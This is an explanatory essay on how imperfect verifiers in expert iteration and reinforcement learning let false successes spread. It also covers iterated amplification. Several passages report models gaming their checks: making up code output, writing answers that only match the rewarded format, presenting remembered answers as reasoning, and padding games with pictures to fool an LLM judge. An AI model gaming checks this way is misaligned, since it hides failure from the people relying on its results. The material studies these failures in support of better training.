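Varied training data helps only if the successes in it are real. In Hex, the rules determine who won, but an answer key or a set of unit tests can accept a failed attempt. Expert iteration then trains on that attempt as a success, because no other part of the loop checks whether answers are correct. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes such a loop as a selection process that removes only the errors the verifier can detect.

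### How a false success spreads

A false success is a wrong attempt that the verifier accepts. Suppose 2% of accepted attempts are false successes, all using the same shortcut. If the shortcut and real solutions passed the check equally often, and the apprentice reproduced its training data exactly, the share of false successes would stay at 2%.

But shortcuts are often easier to carry out. Suppose the shortcut always passes, while an attempt at a real solution passes only half the time because it is long and leaves more room for mistakes. If false successes make up a share $f$ of the training data, their share in the next round is

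$$f_{\text{next}}=\frac{f}{f+\frac12(1-f)}=\frac{2f}{1+f}.$$

| Round | Attempts using the shortcut | Attempts accepted | Problems really solved | False share of accepted attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 51% | 49% | 4% |
| 2 | 4% | 52% | 48% | 8% |
| 4 | 14% | 57% | 43% | 25% |
| 6 | 40% | 70% | 30% | 57% |
| 8 | 72% | 86% | 14% | 84% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% | 4% | 95% |

The acceptance rate rises in every round while the real success rate falls sharply. The example assumes that the apprentice never gets better at real solutions. If it did, the shortcut would spread more slowly, and it would stop spreading once real attempts passed the check as often as shortcut attempts.

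Random errors do much less harm. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyses GRPO with a verifier that accepts every right answer with one probability and every wrong answer with another. Whether the model gets better or worse depends only on which probability is higher. If right answers are more likely to be accepted, wrong answers eventually disappear and the verifier's errors mainly slow learning down, but if wrong answers are more likely to be accepted, they eventually replace the right ones. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python matched this prediction.

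By that measure, the verifier in the example looks excellent. In round 1 it accepts every right answer and only 4% of wrong ones, a difference of 0.96. Training still fails because the errors aren't random. The verifier accepts every wrong answer that uses the shortcut and rejects all other wrong answers.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such patterns in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by using deliberately faulty verifiers to train models to add and subtract decimals. They trained the models with a policy-gradient method related to GRPO.

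- Random errors delayed learning but barely changed the final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in one common format had a similar effect, because the model learned to avoid the format.
- Accepting near misses made accuracy level off too low. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer.
- Accepting any answer that contained the word "Certainly" also made accuracy level off, but accepting any answer with the word "python" reduced it to almost zero.

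When the word was "Certainly", the model added it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. When it was "python", the model wrote code and then made up the output. Training could collapse even if the verifier accepted very few wrong answers at the start, so its initial error rate didn't reliably predict the damage. The decline might be slower in expert iteration, which doesn't directly penalise rejected attempts, but it also makes whatever the verifier accepts more common.

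### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An answer key checks only the final result. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on final answers alone. Four annotators helped sort the faulty reasoning in those answers into six types.

| Type of fault | Example | Cases |
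|---|---|---|
| Ignored conditions | Dividing by $x$ without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Overgeneralisation | Testing a few numbers and declaring a rule for all | 21 |
| Miracle step | Confused working, then suddenly the right answer | 21 |
| Unproved assumption | Assuming a triangle is equilateral when the best one happens to be | 18 |
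| Harmless error | Finding $-5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $\lvert x\rvert$ | 15 |

The miracle step can probably spread further than digit cancelling. Cancelling digits gives the wrong answer for almost every other fraction, so it would usually fail the check against the answer key, while a miracle step can pass whenever the model already has the answer.

Mang and colleagues found signs that it often does. They asked the model for answers without any working and looked at its 64 most likely responses. The correct answer was among them for 83% of problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for the other types. They suspect that the model memorised answers during its original training, though the evidence is only correlational. Training on such solutions would teach the apprentice to present a remembered answer as reasoning, which wouldn't help it solve new problems.

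False successes are also more common on hard problems. If an attempt is right with probability $\alpha$ and a wrong attempt passes with probability $\epsilon$, the false share of accepted attempts is

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}.$$

With $\epsilon=5\%$, the false share is about 5% on a problem the model solves half the time, 31% on one it solves 10% of the time, and 83% on one it solves 1% of the time. So although extra attempts on hard problems can otherwise make training more efficient, they also collect more false successes.

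Human checks show the same trend. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), people judged 28% of accepted answers to be false successes on problems that took two attempts to produce both an accepted and a rejected answer, and 49% on problems that took five to eight. Two language models judging answers in the hardest group put the figure at only 24% and 13%, so they would have been weak replacements for the human check.

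More false successes don't always mean a worse model. Rao and colleagues replaced a fifth of the answers in their key with "0" and trained a model over four rounds with DPO. With 16 attempts per problem, the model matched a false answer in 28% of cases, compared with 4% with two attempts. Yet the 16-attempt model reached 19.1% accuracy, against 12.7% for the two-attempt model, probably because it also collected far more useful training data.

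One remedy is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. Mang and colleagues trained a reward model to score each solution from 0 to 10 against criteria written for that problem. They used it for reinforcement learning and compared the result with training on final answers alone. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Miracle steps fell by 71%. However, about 18% of the solutions with the top score still contained faulty reasoning.

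Rao and colleagues guarded against the invented reasoning that STaR's hints can produce. Their model sees its failed attempt and the correct answer, then writes a correction. The program removes the final answer and keeps the correction only if the model can reach that answer from the remaining reasoning. Without this test, average accuracy fell from 22.2% to 21.0%.

### False successes in Lean

Lean checks whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean defines $3-5$ as 0 for natural numbers. The identity $a-b+b=a$ is true for integers, but it becomes false if a translation declares $a$ and $b$ to be natural numbers. With $a=3$ and $b=5$, the left side is 5.

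A mistranslation can also make a theorem too easy. If it introduces two contradictory assumptions, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean correctly accepts the proof. The apprentice learns no invalid steps from this, but it may learn to look for contradictions that well-translated problems don't contain. Counting these proofs also overstates the apprentice's mathematical ability.

AlphaProof's translation training guarded against this by requiring a proof that each translation was equivalent to an expert's, but that works only where an expert translation exists. *NanoProof* describes a program that gives less weight to any theorem the prover has solved with a single tactic, because no shorter proof is possible. This rule may incidentally help with bad translations, because it also reduces practice on statements they have made trivial.

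A bug in the software around Lean can let invalid proofs through. NanoProof applied tactics through an interface called Lean REPL, which originally didn't use Lean's kernel to check what each tactic produced. The interface accepted 12 invalid proofs that the prover found for problems in miniF2F's validation set. If each was for a different problem, they would have added almost 5 percentage points to the prover's score. One supposedly proved that $x=47/24$, but Lean itself rejects it because part of the argument is missing.

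The search tries many tactics and keeps those that appear to work. It can therefore find flaws in the interface that a human user would rarely encounter, even if the search wasn't designed to look for them.

A later version of the interface checked the entire proof after every tactic. This stopped the invalid proofs but also rejected valid proofs that split into branches, because from inside one branch the other always looked unfinished. NanoProof instead has the kernel check only the part that each tactic adds. If every part is valid, so is the whole proof, and the checking time grows in proportion to the proof's length instead of its square. NanoProof also exports every finished proof and checks it directly in Lean, which protects against mistakes in its own interface.

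### Passing the check without doing the task

In less formal tasks, the check may measure only part of what people want. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write complete video-game projects from short descriptions. In each round, the model wrote eight projects per description, and a program kept those that passed an automatic check. They then retrained the base model on these projects and 111 reference projects.

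A strict check launched the game and required it to start without errors. A lenient check only opened and closed the project, which could succeed even if the game's code was broken. Of 888 early projects, 887 passed the lenient check and 73 passed the strict one.

To compare the checks fairly, the team trained on 67 accepted projects from each. Of the 67 that the lenient check accepted, 54 were broken. On types of game outside the training data, the share of projects that launched cleanly rose from 8.8% to 13.6% with the strict check but was 8.6% with the lenient one. After three rounds with the strict check, the share reached 42.2%.

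The strict check has a gap too, because a game can start without errors and still not match its description. A separate judge, not used in training, counted the projects that both launched and matched their descriptions. These rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100 over the three rounds, a less than threefold increase, while the launch rate rose almost fivefold.

Zhou and colleagues then measured how much different errors hurt training on programming problems, using a 4-billion-parameter model and a fixed amount of training data. When all the accepted programs were correct, the model's success rate rose by 7.4 percentage points. It rose by 3.6 points when half were correct and by 1.9 when a quarter were, so the gain was roughly proportional to the share of correct programs.

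Wrongly rejecting good programs did much less damage than accepting bad ones. In a related experiment, hiding three-quarters of the correct programs for each problem made no measurable difference, as long as enough remained to fill the training set. Replacing a quarter of the training programs with false successes lowered the score by 1.6 points. Sampling more programs didn't make up for a poor check. Drawing 32 per problem instead of 8 added 1.6 points when the check required every test to pass, but had no clear effect when the check accepted programs that were only partly correct.

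A strict check therefore suits expert iteration better than GRPO, which pushes the model away from rejected attempts even when they are correct. The programs that the model wrote during GRPO training had a true score of 0.61 when the verifier wrongly rejected a quarter of correct programs, compared with 0.70 when the verifier was accurate.

The comparisons between good and bad checks used only one round each, so they show the damage from false successes but not how the share of false successes grows over repeated rounds. Reinforcement learning provides clearer evidence that a model can learn to exploit a flawed reward. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that answered questions about charts and was rewarded only for the format of its answers. The reward rose to 4.7 times its initial level, while accuracy rose to only 1.1 times its initial level.

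*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that agents tended to settle on a strategy that earned some reward before they had found the intended one, which may explain why such behaviour persists. In expert iteration, a shortcut found early would fill the first rounds of training data.

Using a language model as the judge can create new shortcuts to a high score. In the video-game benchmark, the official judge was a model that looked at the running game. Replacing a game's plain coloured blocks with ready-made pictures, without changing its code, raised its art score to 1.8 times the original. Randomly chosen pictures raised the score as much as relevant ones. A model trained on the highest-scoring games could therefore learn to add pictures without making the games work better.

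### A person as the expert

Some questions have no usable check. To find out which of two public transport plans is better, a city might have to build one and wait ten years, and people would still disagree about how to weigh its benefits. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes iterated amplification for such problems. This method keeps the loop of expert iteration, but the expert is a person who can ask copies of the apprentice for help.

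1. The person receives a question, such as which transport plan is better.
2. The person divides it into smaller questions about cost, usefulness and risks, and copies of the apprentice answer them.
3. The person combines these answers into a final answer.
4. The apprentice learns to give that final answer directly.

$\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ is the person $H$ working together with the apprentice $X$, and the apprentice trains to imitate the pair. At first the apprentice's answers are random, so the person can answer only simple questions. Once the apprentice has learned those answers, the person can use them to answer slightly harder questions.

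A person could not take part in millions of examples, so a second model learns to imitate how the person chooses subquestions and combines the answers, and then generates most of the training data. Training this second model should require fewer human examples than teaching a model to answer the full questions, because dividing a problem is easier than solving it.

In the method of Christiano and colleagues, what counts as a good answer depends on how the person divides the question and combines the results, including any value judgments. There is no external objective such as winning a game. The method works only if the person and the copies of the model together do better than one copy alone, but even a small advantage gives the apprentice something to learn.

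### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) had already compared amplification with AlphaGo Zero. In amplification, many calls to the apprentice replace the tree search.

Christiano was motivated by safety. It is hard to write a reward that captures everything people care about, and a system that strongly pursues an imperfect reward may do harm. If some step made a system more capable without changing its aims, repeating that step could produce a powerful system whose aims are still acceptable. Christiano thought that letting a well-intentioned system think for longer might be such a step, but that a tree search for a simple real-world goal would not be.

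A commenter objected that every game of Go eventually has a winner, even if the moves are random, and that this result keeps the network's predictions from drifting away from reality. Amplification has no equivalent check, so the apprentice may learn a wrong subanswer and use it in later answers.

Such errors could add up quickly. Suppose the apprentice answers the simplest questions correctly 99% of the time, and each question above that level needs two correct answers from the level below. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, more than a quarter of the answers five levels up are wrong.

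One reply was that AlphaGo Zero is indeed better grounded and more likely to be stable, and that this concern had partly motivated experiments on amplification. Another was that the chain of questions must eventually reach some that the person answers without help. The commenter agreed that this grounds the training data, but pointed out that it doesn't help when a model simulates the process. A simulated person's answer is only another prediction, with no equivalent of the rules that determine who wins a simulated game.

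Another objection was that the copying step might be unsafe, since an apprentice can match the expert's answers in training and still behave differently elsewhere. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version in which the amplified system also inspects the apprentice during training. This might catch some differences, but the amplified system relies on the same apprentice and could share its mistakes.

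### Experiments with a stand-in for the person

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five artificial tasks, such as finding the shortest route through a network. A short program replaced the person and always divided the questions correctly. In one task, a rule rearranged 64 items, and the apprentice had to work out where an item would be after up to 63 applications of the rule. The program divided a question about 20 applications into two questions about 10, with the second starting from the answer to the first.

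The apprentice learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice as much computation. The stand-in program answered only 6,000 to 24,000 requests per task, whereas the model trained on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples.

Errors carried over between levels but stayed small. On the rearrangement task, the expert was slightly less accurate at each level than the apprentice was one level below. The set-up helped limit these errors. Basic facts, such as where one application of the rule moves an item, were always correct, and the program could return a question mark when subanswers conflicted. The questions became harder only after the apprentice could predict at least 85% of the expert's answers.

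These results show that the loop can be stable without a reward for the final answer, provided the questions divide cleanly and the stand-in for the person is reliable. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that they provide no evidence that people can usefully divide complicated real questions. A person who regularly overlooked the same risk in transport plans would pass that habit on to the apprentice, and there would be no final score to expose it.
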